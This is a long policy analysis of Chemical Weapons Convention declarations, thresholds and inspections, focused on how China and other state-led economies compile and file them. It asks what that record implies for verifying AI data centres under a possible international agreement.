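# Chemical Weapons Convention declarations and inspections in state-led economies, and what they imply for AI data centres

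## What the Convention asks of civilian chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. It came into force on 29 April 1997 and has 193 states parties. Only Israel, Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan remain outside it. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, implements the treaty. Its permanent staff, the Secretariat, process what governments report and send out inspectors.

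For a quarter of a century, much of the work under the Convention concerned old arsenals. Member states had declared 72,304 tons of chemical weapons, and the United States finished destroying the last declared stockpile in July 2023, according to the OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025), a background paper for a United Nations conference. The task now is largely to make sure that nobody makes chemical weapons again, and much of it takes place at civilian factories. By the end of August 2025, the Secretariat had carried out 4,891 industry inspections in more than 80 countries.

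### Why a weapons ban reaches ordinary factories

Triethanolamine is used in shampoos, cleaning products and cement additives. It can also be used to make a blister agent, a weapon that burns the skin, eyes and lungs. Banning the substance by treaty would shut down a great deal of harmless business, but without any controls a weapons maker could buy or produce as much as it liked.

Article II of the *Chemical Weapons Convention*, published in full by the OPCW, defines a chemical weapon by its purpose. Toxic chemicals and their precursors (the ingredients used to make them) are chemical weapons unless they are intended for a permitted purpose and held in types and quantities that fit it. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research and protection against chemical attack. The same drum of triethanolamine can therefore be legal at a cosmetics factory and illegal in a weapons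 programme. Laboratory tests can't show which use is intended, but inspectors can check who makes the chemical, where, how much of it, and where it goes next.

Article VI gives every state party the right to make and use toxic chemicals for permitted purposes. In return, each state must declare certain chemicals and plants every year and let inspectors in to check. From the start, the same article has also required the Secretariat to avoid "undue intrusion" into legitimate chemical activity and forbidden states to apply the rules in a way that hampers economic development.

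### Three lists and a catch-all

The treaty sorts chemicals of concern into three lists, called Schedules. Schedule 1 covers chemicals, such as nerve agents, that states developed or used mainly as weapons and that have little or no peaceful use. A state may hold at most one tonne of these in total, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. Schedule 2 chemicals can go into weapons production but have some legitimate uses, and industry does not make them in large quantities. Schedule 3 chemicals, such as triethanolamine, can also go into weapons, but industry makes them in bulk for legitimate uses.

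A fourth category covers plants that may never handle a listed chemical. A factory that makes pesticide ingredients or dyes could have reactors, pipework and staff that would also suit weapons work. The treaty calls such a plant an "other chemical production facility", or OCPF. The category is broad because it includes makers of "discrete organic chemicals", which are nearly all carbon compounds except carbon's oxides and sulphides and metal carbonates. Sites that make only hydrocarbons or explosives are exempt. A lower declaration threshold applies to chemicals that contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, which occur in many known nerve and blister agents.

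Governments declare plant sites, each consisting of one or more plants in one place under one operational control, together with shared offices, laboratories and warehouses. A plant is a fairly self-contained building or area within the site. A huge complex with one operator is therefore a single entry, while an industrial park with twenty operators could be twenty entries.

The table gives the yearly tonnages above which the duties apply. The figures come from the Verification Annex, which contains the treaty's detailed rules. Those for OCPFs are in *Verification Annex Part IX*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site.

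| Category | Activity that counts | Government must declare above | Routine inspection possible above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Production | Any amount at the state's single small-scale facility or its one other facility for protective work; 100 g at other research, medical or pharmaceutical facilities | Every declared facility |
| Schedule 2, part A, chemicals marked with an asterisk | Production, processing or consumption | 1 kg | 10 kg |
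| Schedule 2, part A, all others | Production, processing or consumption | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2, part B | Production, processing or consumption | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | Production | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| OCPF, all unlisted organic chemicals at the site together | Production by synthesis | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| OCPF, one unlisted chemical containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | Production by synthesis | 30 tonnes at a plant | 200 tonnes at a plant |

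India's National Authority (NACWC) tells companies in *Thresholds* that inspection thresholds are generally ten times the declaration thresholds. This is true only for Schedule 2. For Schedule 3, the ratio is below seven. For an ordinary OCPF, the two thresholds are the same, so inspectors may visit any such site once its government has declared it.

Triethanolamine shows how the Schedule 3 thresholds work. A government need not declare a factory that makes 25 tonnes of it a year. At 50 tonnes the government must declare the site, but it gives the output only as a range, in this case 30 to 200 tonnes. At 300 tonnes the Secretariat can also select the site for inspection. The thresholds apply only to production, so they do not cover a shampoo maker that buys the chemical.

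Governments also report national totals for each Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemical, with imports and exports broken down by trading partner. The OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2022), the Secretariat's guide for governments, gives the example of a country that imports 100 tonnes of a mixture containing 40% triethanolamine and so adds 40 tonnes to its total. Mixtures with 30% or less of a Schedule 3 chemical are not counted. The exporting state reports the same trade, so the Secretariat can compare the two figures.

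The amount of detail falls steeply from one category to the next. A Schedule 2 declaration gives the exact quantities of each chemical, the capacity of each plant and the purpose of the production. An OCPF entry gives a name, an operator, an address, the site's main activities, a rough count of plants and a broad range for output, but need not name any chemicals. Yet OCPFs can make up most of what a country declares. In Britain, 66 organisations filed OCPF declarations in 2025, compared with nine for Schedule 2, one for Schedule 1 and none for Schedule 3, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026).

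### The yearly cycle and the people who run it

A state that joins the treaty has 30 days to make its first declaration. After that it reports on a fixed calendar, partly looking back and partly looking ahead:

- By 31 March it declares the previous year's activity in all categories and updates its list of OCPFs.
- By early October it declares what its Schedule 1 facilities expect to do in the coming year.
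- By 1 November or thereabouts it declares what its Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 sites expect to do.

If a Schedule 2 or 3 site later plans additional activity, the government must declare it at least five days before the work begins. Governments do not declare planned activity at OCPFs, so the Secretariat always works from the previous year's data on them. To account for this lag, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), on its page *Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)*, asks makers of unlisted organic chemicals to report by 14 December if their 2026 output will not exceed 200 tonnes. A plant that does not report this could be inspected in the first three months of 2027, before the United States has filed its figures for 2026.

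China's recent filings illustrate the calendar. It declared its Schedule 1 activity for 2024 on 12 March 2025 and the rest of that year's activity on 21 March. It filed its Schedule 1 projections for 2026 on 15 September 2025 and its plans for Schedule 2 and 3 sites on 31 October, one day before the deadline. The dates come from the OPCW Secretariat's note *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026), which lists who filed and when.

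All these duties fall on governments. The OPCW has no direct authority over companies, so Article VII requires each state to ban its citizens and firms from doing what the treaty forbids the state to do, and to back the ban with criminal law. Each state must also set up a National Authority, the office that deals with the OPCW on its behalf. Britain's is part of its energy department. Each year it contacts about 350 organisations, which are legally required to answer. It collects their figures in a secure online database and sends the national declaration to the OPCW in The Hague.

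Each National Authority largely decides for itself how to find its plants. The Secretariat's handbook states that the guidelines for national totals cover how a state should report its data, not how it should collect them. For other chemical production facilities (OCPFs), a government that cannot compile the list may ask the Secretariat for help, and the two then consult to settle any question about whether the list is complete.

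The Secretariat checks declarations and asks states about any that look wrong. If a gap or error leaves it unable to tell whether a site is open to inspection, and the state does not reply within 90 days, it informs the Executive Council, the governing body of 41 member states. It must also report to the Council any doubts about compliance that it could not resolve with the state concerned.

### Routine inspections and challenge inspections

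In a routine inspection, the Secretariat checks a site against its declaration. It chooses from the declared sites, up to a yearly limit for each country, and sends inspectors at a few days' notice under agreed rules of access. At a Schedule 2 site, they check that nobody is making Schedule 1 chemicals, that production matches the declared figures and that nobody has diverted the chemicals to a forbidden use. At an OCPF, they check only that the site is consistent with its declaration and that no Schedule 1 chemicals are present. Routine inspections involve no accusation, and the British government describes them as a confidence-building measure.

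A state party that suspects another of violating the Convention may demand a challenge inspection anywhere on that state's territory, at declared or undeclared sites, and the accused state has no right to refuse. Three-quarters of the Executive Council can stop the inspection within 12 hours if they find the request frivolous, abusive or outside the treaty's scope. As of October 2025, no state had requested a challenge inspection.

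Routine inspectors choose plants from a list written by the inspected government. They can find that a listed plant makes more than the government declared, or something different, but they will never select a plant that is missing from the list. They can reach an unlisted plant against its government's wishes only if another state knows or suspects that it exists and is willing to say so.

### What outsiders can know

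Nearly all of this information is confidential. Under the treaty's Confidentiality Annex, a state can make information about itself confidential simply by designating it so. The OPCW may publish general information on how the treaty is working if its governing bodies decide to, and it may release anything else with the express consent of the state concerned. It publishes very little beyond that. The same rules cover reports of individual inspections, and inspectors must keep what they learn confidential even after they leave the job.

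Other governments see more than the public does. On request, the Secretariat sends them the list of declared Schedule 2 sites, with names, operators, addresses, main activities and chemicals. The OPCW's treaty text does not specify tonnages for that list.

Researchers, journalists and neighbours of a plant have only three kinds of evidence, all limited: totals, Secretariat notes, and what states choose to publish about themselves. The Secretariat note that gives the exact dates of China's filings does not give the number of sites in them. In its report, the British government counts five routine inspections in 2025 without naming the industrial sites, and says the OPCW acknowledged "first-class co-operation" at all of them. That may well be true, but outsiders cannot check the government's account against what the inspectors wrote.

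### Two expectations about state control

A state-led economy here means one in which the state owns or directs a large share of major firms, whether or not the government is authoritarian. Examples include China, the Gulf monarchies, and India, which is a democracy. There are two plausible but opposite guesses about how such states will behave under a system that relies on governments to declare their own industry.

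State control might make declaration easier. A ministry that owns a plant, or approves its investments, should already know that the plant exists and roughly what it makes. It can order the manager to fill in the declaration form without risking a lawsuit over trade secrets. If so, state-led economies should file nearly complete lists on time, and few declarable plants should turn up later.

The other guess is that state control makes hiding easier, because the state owns the plant, regulates it and declares it. A government that wants to keep a private plant off the list needs the company to stay silent, and the company has shareholders, insurers and lawyers with their own interests. A state plant has fewer such outsiders. On this view, omissions should cluster at the sites the state cares most about and come to light mainly through foreign intelligence, defectors or a change of regime,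 and rarely through the declaration system.

Both guesses could be right about the same country. A government might accurately list a thousand dye and pesticide plants and leave out one laboratory. Good figures for ordinary plants therefore support the first guess but are only weak evidence against the second. A government may also know less about the plants it owns than either guess assumes, if the ministry that owns a plant on paper never talks to the office that compiles the list.

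The same question now arises for AI data centres, which house the specialised processors that companies use to train and run AI models. Processors that answer customers' questions can also train a system that other governments would regard as a threat, and the hardware does not show which use its owner intends. Any agreement between states to limit or monitor the most powerful AI work would need some way to find these sites, have governments declare them and let outsiders check. Most of the sites are commercial property, and some of the most important are in China, where the state owns or steers many of the firms involved. The CWC has imposed a comparable requirement on civilian industry in China and other state-led economies for almost thirty years.

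## How state-led governments find and declare their plants

China declares more chemical plant sites than any other state, and it has published the rules its officials use to compile the list. The rules show how a factory gets from its building permit to its entry in the national declaration, and how much of that process depends on state ownership.

China's cabinet, the State Council, issued its *Regulations on the Administration of Controlled Chemicals* (1995) in December 1995, sixteen months before the Convention came into force. The regulations divide chemicals into four categories. The first three correspond to the treaty's Schedules and the fourth to its other chemical production facilities (OCPFs). Anyone who makes, trades or uses controlled chemicals must report the data and the purpose to the authorities.

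The Ministry of Chemical Industry was originally responsible for the system, and its *Detailed Rules* (1997) expressly covered foreign-owned firms, joint ventures and one-person businesses as well as state factories. That ministry no longer exists. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which oversees much of Chinese manufacturing, took over the job and is now China's National Authority under the Convention.

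MIIT rewrote the rules in 2018. It gave two main reasons in its *Explanation of the Draft Revised Detailed Rules*, which a local government website posted in 2021. The first was that the OPCW was shifting its focus from stockpiles to factories, which affected China most because it had more inspectable sites than any other country. The second was that the old rules did not fully set out the conditions, procedures and deadlines for permits.

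### One factory's route to the declaration

A company in Jiangsu, on China's east coast, might want to make the weedkiller glufosinate. Glufosinate contains phosphorus, so it belongs to the more tightly controlled part of the fourth category. Two of the chemicals used to make it are in Schedule 2.

In China, a company needs permission before it builds a plant to make controlled chemicals. Under the *Detailed Rules for the Implementation of the Regulations on Controlled Chemicals* (2018), issued by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), the company applies to the provincial industry department, which has 20 working days to review the application and pass it to MIIT. MIIT then has another 20 working days to decide.

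Once the plant is finished, the company has 40 working days to request a completion check. The province must fail the plant if its tested capacity is 150% or more of the design capacity. This rule should catch a company that gets approval for a small plant and builds a large one. The company then applies for a special production licence, valid for five years. Provincial experts visit the site, and the company must show that it can carry out its duties under the Convention and has not broken the controlled-chemicals rules in the past five years.

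Before a factory declares anything, the government knows where it is, who runs it, what it makes and how much it could make.

Declaring is a separate process, which MIIT set out in its *Work Standards for Controlled Chemicals Data Reporting and Convention Declarations*. The standards took effect on a trial basis on 19 February 2025, according to their entry in ChemRadar's database of chemical regulations (2025). The province gives each new firm a code, the firm registers an account in MIIT's online system, and the national office activates the account. The table traces the yearly report on past activities.

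| Who acts | What they do | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| National office in MIIT | Sends out the notice that starts the round | By 30 November |
| Province | Passes the notice to cities, which pass it to firms | 10 working days after the notice |
| Firm | Enters its figures online and sends up a stamped copy | 35 working days after the notice |
| City | Checks and adds up the figures; may send county or chemical-park officials to the plant | In time for the province's deadline |
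| Province | Reviews the figures and sends them to Beijing with a list of closed sites | 50 working days after the notice |
| Firm | Corrects entries that the national office has sent back | 3 working days |
| National office | Compiles the declaration, gets it approved and sends it to the OPCW through diplomats | The treaty deadline, 31 March |

A firm has 35 working days from the end of November, until about 20 January, which leaves less than three weeks after the year ends to settle its final figures. It must appoint someone who knows chemistry to enter the figures, and its legal representative or a representative of the facility must check them.

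The most useful check is at the provincial level, where reviewers compare each firm's figures with earlier years, with similar products at other firms and with the firm's permits. If the Jiangsu company had a licence for the two Schedule 2 ingredients but reported only weedkiller, the reviewers should notice the mismatch. If a domestic check, an OPCW query or an inspection report later reveals an error, the province has ten working days to get a correction to Beijing.

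MIIT also requires a firm that expects to exceed its declared plans for Schedule 2 or 3 chemicals to report this at least 20 working days before the work starts. This leaves time for paperwork before the treaty's deadline, which is five days before the work starts.

The National Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Office is MIIT's work-safety department under a second name, according to a Yicai news item on draft export guidance (2026). A joint meeting of 17 government bodies oversees the office, deals with questions that cross ministries, proposes changes to the law and coordinates the reception of inspectors. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reports in its *Report on the Implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention in China* (2023) that areas with a large chemical industry also have city and county offices for the Convention.

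In May 2025 the joint meeting called for closer coordination between departments and provinces, according to GMT8 Press's *Inter-Ministerial Joint Meeting on Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025). Official meetings in China routinely call for better coordination, so the 2025 call is only slight evidence of a problem.

### What the list contains, and what licensing misses

China's declaration for 2022 listed 1,450 plant sites. According to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 1,390 of these were above the inspection threshold, about 28% of all inspectable sites in the world. That implies a world total of roughly 5,000 inspectable sites.

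The total had hardly changed in eight years. According to the *Report on China's Implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2015), China declared 1,425 industrial facilities for 2014: 38 for Schedule 2 chemicals, 176 for Schedule 3 and 1,211 in the fourth category.

The fourth category therefore made up 85% of the list, but only those of its chemicals that contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine require building approval and a production licence. A factory that makes 5,000 tonnes a year of a dye ingredient with none of those elements needs neither. It must still report its output, but the provincial reviewer has no controlled-chemicals production licence to check the report against. The figure of 1,211 includes both kinds of plant, so it does not show how many are outside the licensing system.

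For plants outside it, a complete list depends on firms realising that their products are covered and on local officials knowing which firms to ask. Officials have not always known which firms these were. In April 2019 the Xinjiang Department of Industry and Information Technology (2019) told its prefectures to find out which local firms made or used controlled chemicals. It described the firms as numerous, scattered, often small and uneven in their technology, and asked for a table of them by 1 May, less than four weeks later. New national rules had just come into force, so this may have been partly a routine update. But China had by then been filing declarations for more than twenty years, and a department with a reliable list would have had little reason to ask for a new count.

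Spot checks don't close this gap, because a factory that has never registered can't be selected. In Chongqing, inspectors draw firms at random from those the city already knows about. The city planned to inspect 18% of its controlled-chemicals firms in 2025, which came to two firms, according to the Chongqing Economic and Information Commission's *2025 Enforcement Inspection Plan for Controlled Chemicals* (2025). That implies a list of about eleven firms for a municipality of some 30 million people. The inspectors look at permits, records and reports to the government, so they may well find errors at the firms they visit.

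Some cities and counties have given the work to an office outside the industry department, as MIIT acknowledged when it revised the rules. Officials there may have little contact with the people who deal with chemical companies every day.

The fines are small. A company that builds a controlled plant without approval faces a fine of 10,000 to 30,000 yuan (roughly $1,400 to $4,200). The province can also order it to stop work and dismantle the plant, which is a much stronger deterrent. Refusing an international inspection carries a warning and a fine of up to 30,000 yuan under the 2018 rules.

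### Reporting under statute

Britain and the United States rely mainly on a legal duty to report. The British government asks firms even about amounts far too small to require a declaration for each site. According to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, 253 organisations reported activity with Schedule 2 or 3 chemicals below the declaration thresholds in 2025, while nine filed full Schedule 2 declarations. Officials can therefore be in contact with a firm well before it crosses a threshold. In China, officials learn about plants similarly early through building permits.

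These small-quantity reports cover only Schedules 2 and 3, so Britain, much like China, has a weak spot in ordinary organic chemicals that appear on no list. The number of British organisations declaring these chemicals fell from 153 in 1998 to 66 in 2025. The totals alone can't show how many closed, how many fell below the threshold and how many stopped reporting.

In the United States, about 725 businesses report to the Commerce Department each year, according to PolicyRisk's *Commerce Tracks 725 Firms' Chemicals for Weapons Treaty Compliance* (2025), a summary of an official notice. This figure counts businesses and China's counts plant sites, so comparing them does not give a fair measure of relative size.

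Hong Kong is a small example of the statutory approach within China's own declaration. Hong Kong and Macao make their own rules and file through Beijing, as the Foreign Ministry explains in *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025). A Hong Kong operator whose output of unlisted organic chemicals exceeds the treaty threshold must report to the Director-General of Trade and Industry by 31 January, according to the Trade and Industry Department's *Reporting Requirements under the Chemical Weapons (Convention) Ordinance*. The operator must keep production records for three years, while a mainland factory making the same chemical must keep them for at least one year.

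India also works through a statute, the Chemical Weapons Convention Act of 2000, which gives the treaty the force of law and requires a government enforcement officer to accompany every inspection team. India's National Authority explains in its training manual, *Chemical Industry Inspections*, that the country declares an OCPF once and then sends in changes each year. The list therefore stays complete only if someone notices when a new factory opens or an old one passes 200 tonnes.

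For Russia, Iran and the Gulf states, the OPCW's yearly survey of national laws provides weaker evidence. By July 2025, 126 states had adopted at least one measure on declarable industry, according to the OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025). Some of them have reported no declarable plants, while other states that do have such plants had yet to report any measure. The survey relies on governments' own reports, and when a government does not reply, as 57 did not in 2025, the Secretariat generally carries over its previous answer. The survey can show that a state has a law, but not whether officials look for plants.

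### Whether state ownership helps

The mainland Chinese rules barely use an advantage guessed at in the previous section, that a ministry that owns a plant already knows about it and can order the manager to declare. State-owned firms have no separate reporting channel. When a group operates in several provinces, each subsidiary reports in the province where its plant is located. A refinery in Urumqi that belongs to China National Petroleum Corporation (CNPC), the state oil company, would report any controlled chemicals through the local industry office, just as a private dye maker would, and CNPC's head office in Beijing would have no formal role.

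Chinese officials know about chemical plants in large part through the permit system, which also covers private and foreign firms. A government that owned no chemical plants could require the same permits, so China's experience is better evidence for licensing than for state ownership.

State ownership could still help in ways that the rules do not show. The Communist Party has a say in who runs the big state companies, so a manager who hopes for promotion has a reason to file declarations on time. State firms may also be easier to enlist for exercises. In August 2016 the National Implementation Office staged a practice inspection at CNPC's petrochemical plant in Urumqi, attended by a senior MIIT official, according to its *Report on China's Implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016). But one exercise is little evidence that state firms are more willing than private ones, since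 MIIT might have found a private firm that was just as willing.

A proper test would compare late, wrong and missing declarations from state-owned and private plants in the same province. Neither the OPCW's published figures nor China's totals separate the two. Many Chinese chemical firms are private, and some are foreign. One of the plants that inspectors visited in November 2026 belongs to the Shanghai plastics subsidiary of Mitsubishi Gas Chemical, a Japanese company, as MIIT reported in *Three Shanghai and Jiangsu Companies Pass OPCW On-Site Inspections* (2026). China's total of 1,450 sites therefore covers its chemical industry as a whole and does not show how state-owned firms behave.

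Unlike Britain's annual report, MIIT's notices name the industrial firms that inspectors have visited. *Three Zhejiang and Anhui Companies Pass OPCW On-Site Inspections* (2026), for example, names a drug maker, a fine-chemicals firm and a technology company. A researcher could look up the owners of such firms one at a time, but this would cover only the inspected plants, which may not be typical of the whole list.

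The confidential declarations would not directly show who ultimately owns a plant either. They have a field for the owner, but the *Work Standards* tell firms to enter whoever holds the right to use the land, which is usually the company itself. A subsidiary of a state group can therefore appear under its own name. Even with every form, the Secretariat would need company records to identify the ultimate owner.

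### Plants with military owners

The Institute of Chemical Defence, part of the Academy of Military Sciences, runs China's single small-scale facility for Schedule 1 chemicals. In March 2015 China declared that facility and a second laboratory at the institute separately from its industrial sites, according to the 2015 implementation report. Under the current rules, anyone who makes Schedule 1 chemicals reports to MIIT itself rather than through a city or province.

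Ordinary chemical plants that belong to defence-industrial groups are harder to trace. The 2018 rules apply to everyone who makes controlled chemicals in China and do not exempt military owners, so on paper these plants report to the local industry office. Some will be lawfully absent from declarations because the treaty exempts factories that make only explosives, a typical product of such groups. But Hong Kong's Trade and Industry Department tells operators that a site must still report if any of its plants also makes other unlisted organic chemicals above the threshold.

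The Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, an unusual case, is a paramilitary state organisation that runs towns, farms and companies across Xinjiang. Under the *Work Standards*, its industry department has the same role as a province's. It collects figures from firms in its territory, reviews them and sends them straight to the national office. Where the Corps owns the firm, it both runs the plant and checks the plant's declaration.

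Elsewhere, the body that owns a plant is at least separate from the body that checks it. The local office has the right to inspect any producer, and the producer may not refuse or conceal information. But the rules contain no procedure for a plant whose work is a military secret, and a county official who came to collect statistics there might be refused entry.

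## How timely, accurate and complete the declarations have been

A government can file its declaration on time but get many of the figures wrong, or describe every listed plant correctly but leave another out. The Secretariat publishes exact filing dates, and inspections and trade figures reveal many errors, but hardly any public evidence shows whether plants are missing.

### Who files on time

The share of states declaring on time peaked just before the pandemic. For activity in 2018, 84 of 93 states (90%) met the deadline, the best result since 1997, according to the OPCW's *Review of the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2023). For 2021, 67 of 82 (82%) met it. The Secretariat linked the fall to COVID-19, but the rate has not recovered. Among states with activity to declare, 68 of 88 filed on time for 2023 and 69 of 90 for 2024, or 77% in both years.

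These rates leave out states that file nothing. Kazakhstan updated its list of other chemical production facilities (OCPFs) for 2023 three days late. A year after the deadline for 2024, it was not listed among the states that had filed, so it does not count as late for that year.

The dates below come from the OPCW note of April 2026 and the OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2023 and 2024* (2025). They cover Schedules 2 and 3 and other chemical production facilities (OCPFs).

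| State | For 2023 (due 30 March 2024) | For 2024 (due 31 March 2025) | For 2025: filed by 31 March 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | 20 March 2024 | 20 February 2025 | Yes |
| Iran | 15 March 2024 | 5 March 2025 | No |
| Russia | 19 March 2024 | 11 March 2025 | Yes |
| China | 28 March 2024 | 21 March 2025 | Yes |
| Cuba | 27 March 2024 | 29 March 2025 | Yes |
| Belgium | 27 March 2024 | 1 April 2025 | Yes |
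| Ireland | 1 May 2024 | 2 April 2025 | No |
| Oman | 28 October and 7 November 2024 | 8 April 2025 | Yes |
| Denmark | 15 April 2024 | 16 April 2025 | No |
| Viet Nam | 16 April 2024 | 29 April 2025 | No |
| Turkmenistan | Nothing by 31 March 2025 | 19 November 2025 | No |
| Kuwait | 13 June 2024 | 30 March 2026 | Yes |

State control does not explain the pattern well. China, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Cuba met all three deadlines, which fits the guess that state control makes declaring easier. But Kuwait, like Saudi Arabia, is an oil monarchy with large state firms, and it filed its figures for 2024 one day short of a year late. Viet Nam missed three deadlines in a row, and so did Denmark and Ireland. Of the 21 states that filed late for 2024, seven missed the deadline by only eight days or less.

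A sizeable chemical industry may matter more. Only states with Schedule 2 or 3 plants have to declare planned activity at them, and 35 of the 37 states with such plans for 2026 filed on time. Belgium and Türkiye missed the deadline by a few days. China, Russia, Iran and Saudi Arabia filed on time, according to the OPCW's *Status of Submission of Annual Declarations Regarding Anticipated Activities* (2025). This declaration is also easier to complete than the main one because it covers far fewer sites.

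Lateness matters because the Secretariat then has to choose inspection sites from an old list, but the practical damage is probably small. According to the OPCW's annual report for 2024 (OPCW, 2025), 96.3% of states with declarable OCPFs updated their lists at least in part, and these updates covered 99.5% of the plants. The states that sent no update therefore had very few plants.

Early declarations are not necessarily accurate either. Uzbekistan's declaration of its activity in 2024 is dated 5 December 2024, almost four weeks before the year ended, so at least some of its figures must have been estimates.

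### Errors at declared plants

According to the OPCW, inspectors carried out 200 industrial inspections in 2024 and, after 108 of them, recommended that the inspected country's government add information to its declaration. The figure does not show whether the problems were missing details or serious misstatements. The inspectors recorded no formal uncertainty about compliance at any of the 200 sites.

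The most frequent errors concern a site's main activities, its capacity to make Schedule 2 chemicals, the codes for its groups of organic products, and the number of plants on the site. China (2023) listed these errors in a position paper for the treaty's five-yearly review conference, citing the Secretariat's inspection findings.

Honest managers could easily make these mistakes. Different managers might count two production lines under one roof as one plant or two. If a reactor makes a flame retardant for three months a year and something else the rest of the time, a manager may report its capacity for three months or for twelve.

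Some errors are more serious than others. A site's capacity shows how much of a weapons ingredient it could make if its owner's intentions changed, so a cheat would have a reason to understate it. Giving the wrong product code for a dye factory would usually be of little use to anyone.

The OPCW says inspectors at Schedule 3 sites have often found mistakes in more basic entries, including the name, address, owner or operator, and purpose and range of production. Errors about owners make the declarations an even poorer guide to which plants the state controls.

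In three of the 137 OCPF inspections in 2024, inspectors found that the site was on the inspection list only because of declaration errors. If the same share held for all 4,441 inspectable OCPFs, about a hundred would be on the list by mistake. This estimate is very rough, because it rests on three cases and the Secretariat does not give every site an equal chance of selection. Some of these cases are nobody's fault, since a plant may have cut its output after the year the declaration covers.

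Inspections are much better at exposing overstatement than understatement. Suppose a factory makes 12 tonnes a year of a chemical in part B of Schedule 2, for which routine inspection is possible above 10 tonnes. If the government declares 9 tonnes, the site is still declared, but the Secretariat can't select it for routine inspection. Of the 457 Schedule 2 sites that governments had declared by the end of 2024, 229 were above the inspection threshold. Routine inspectors can't check whether the figures declared for the other 228 are too low.

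### Imports and exports that do not match

The Secretariat can check declared trade in Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals without visiting a plant, because the importing and exporting states both report it. If their figures differ by more than the declaration threshold, the Secretariat records a "transfer discrepancy" and writes to both governments.

Governments declared 807 transfers above the threshold for 2023, and 567 of them (70%) showed discrepancies, involving 89 states, according to the OPCW. *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022), a summary by the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, gives a similar figure for 2019, when 581 of 817 transfers (71%) showed discrepancies, involving 92 states.

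The OPCW's *Guidance for Completing the Transfer Discrepancies Reply Form* (2022) works through an invented case involving two Schedule 3 chemicals, triethanolamine (a shampoo ingredient) and the closely related methyldiethanolamine. The threshold for each is 30 tonnes.

| Chemical | Exporter's first figure | Importer's figure | Exporter's corrected figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methyldiethanolamine | 55 tonnes | 20 tonnes | 35 tonnes |
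| Triethanolamine | "Under 30 tonnes" (11 in its records) | 32 tonnes | 31 tonnes |

The first row shows a gap of 35 tonnes, so the Secretariat writes to both states. It does not query the second row, because the exporter has given no exact figure to compare. The exporter checks its records and finds that it recorded 20 tonnes of triethanolamine as methyldiethanolamine. It moves the 20 tonnes from one row to the other, which leaves gaps of 15 tonnes and 1 tonne. Both are under 30 tonnes, so the Secretariat no longer counts a discrepancy, although nobody has explained the remaining 15 tonnes.

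Other mismatches occur even when both countries declare correctly. If a ship leaves with 100 tonnes in December and arrives in January, the exporter declares the cargo in the first year and the importer declares it in the second, so their figures differ in both years.

National rules also make some declarations incomplete. Some governments ask a company to report its exports only if they exceed the treaty's threshold, but the treaty applies the threshold to the country's total exports. In another example in the guidance, a state misses its smaller exporters for this reason and declares 1.2 tonnes of a Schedule 2 chemical, while the importing state declares 2.6 tonnes.

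Declarations also contain simple mistakes. Officials enter litres as kilograms or kilograms as tonnes. "1,500 tonnes" means fifteen hundred tonnes in some countries and one and a half in others. Some exporters name a country that the cargo only passed through, and some governments don't know what moves through their free-trade zones.

A government answers the Secretariat's letter on a form that lists possible causes of the mismatch. Choosing any of several of these causes also gives the Secretariat permission to amend the declaration. The guidance does not ask for shipping documents. A government can also reply that it has checked its figures and found no error, which leaves the mismatch unresolved. Because the trade data are confidential, a government replying by ordinary email must use a code instead of naming the other country.

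With 567 mismatches in one year, a state that diverted 40 tonnes of a weapons ingredient could hope to pass off the gap as a late shipment or a typing error. It would still run a risk, because the trading partner has its own records and might object. But since 70% of the larger trades show a mismatch, mismatches give the Secretariat little help in deciding which trades are suspicious.

Trade in Schedule 1 chemicals, the most dangerous category, shows that exporting and importing states' declarations can match. Of the 29 transfers declared for 2023, both states had reported 28. These shipments are rare, and governments notify them one by one. Doing the same for Schedules 2 and 3, with about 579,000 tonnes of declared trade in 2023, would take far more work.

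### Whether unclear rules are to blame

China attributes most errors to unclear instructions. In its position paper, China said companies commonly have difficulty identifying unlisted organic chemicals and declaring the plants that make them. It also argued that trade mismatches come from differences in how countries collect data, not from neglect or deliberate falsehood.

Its main remedy for plant declarations is a catalogue of about 9,000 discrete organic chemicals, the class that OCPFs make. Chinese officials compiled it in 2018, cross-checked it with the Secretariat, and published it in 2019 as a free download. Each entry gives the chemical's names, registry number, formula, structure, main use and product group code, and whether it contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine.

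A clerk at a dye factory can look up a product by its registry number and copy the right code into the form. The entry also shows whether the lower declaration threshold applies. This addresses a common error, wrong product codes, and should help officials who don't know which local firms to ask.

The catalogue doesn't show how to count the plants at a site or calculate capacity, and it doesn't help a firm that doesn't know it has to report. Its nine thousand entries cover only a small fraction of known organic chemicals, so a manager who doesn't find a product there might wrongly conclude that it doesn't count. The position paper gives no error rates from before and after 2019, so the catalogue's effect is unknown.

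China also wants the Secretariat to build a similar database for all states, write instructions for declaring main activities and capacity, and set uniform rules for trade data, including goods in transit and shipments at the turn of the year.

The OPCW guidance supports part of China's argument. Year-end shipments and differing national thresholds are procedural problems that can produce mismatched declarations even when officials on both sides are careful. But the guidance also lists drafting errors as one of the most frequent causes and misidentified chemicals as a common one. A clear rule won't stop an official from typing tonnes instead of kilograms, an error that has more to do with carelessness or a shortage of trained staff than with confusion about the treaty.

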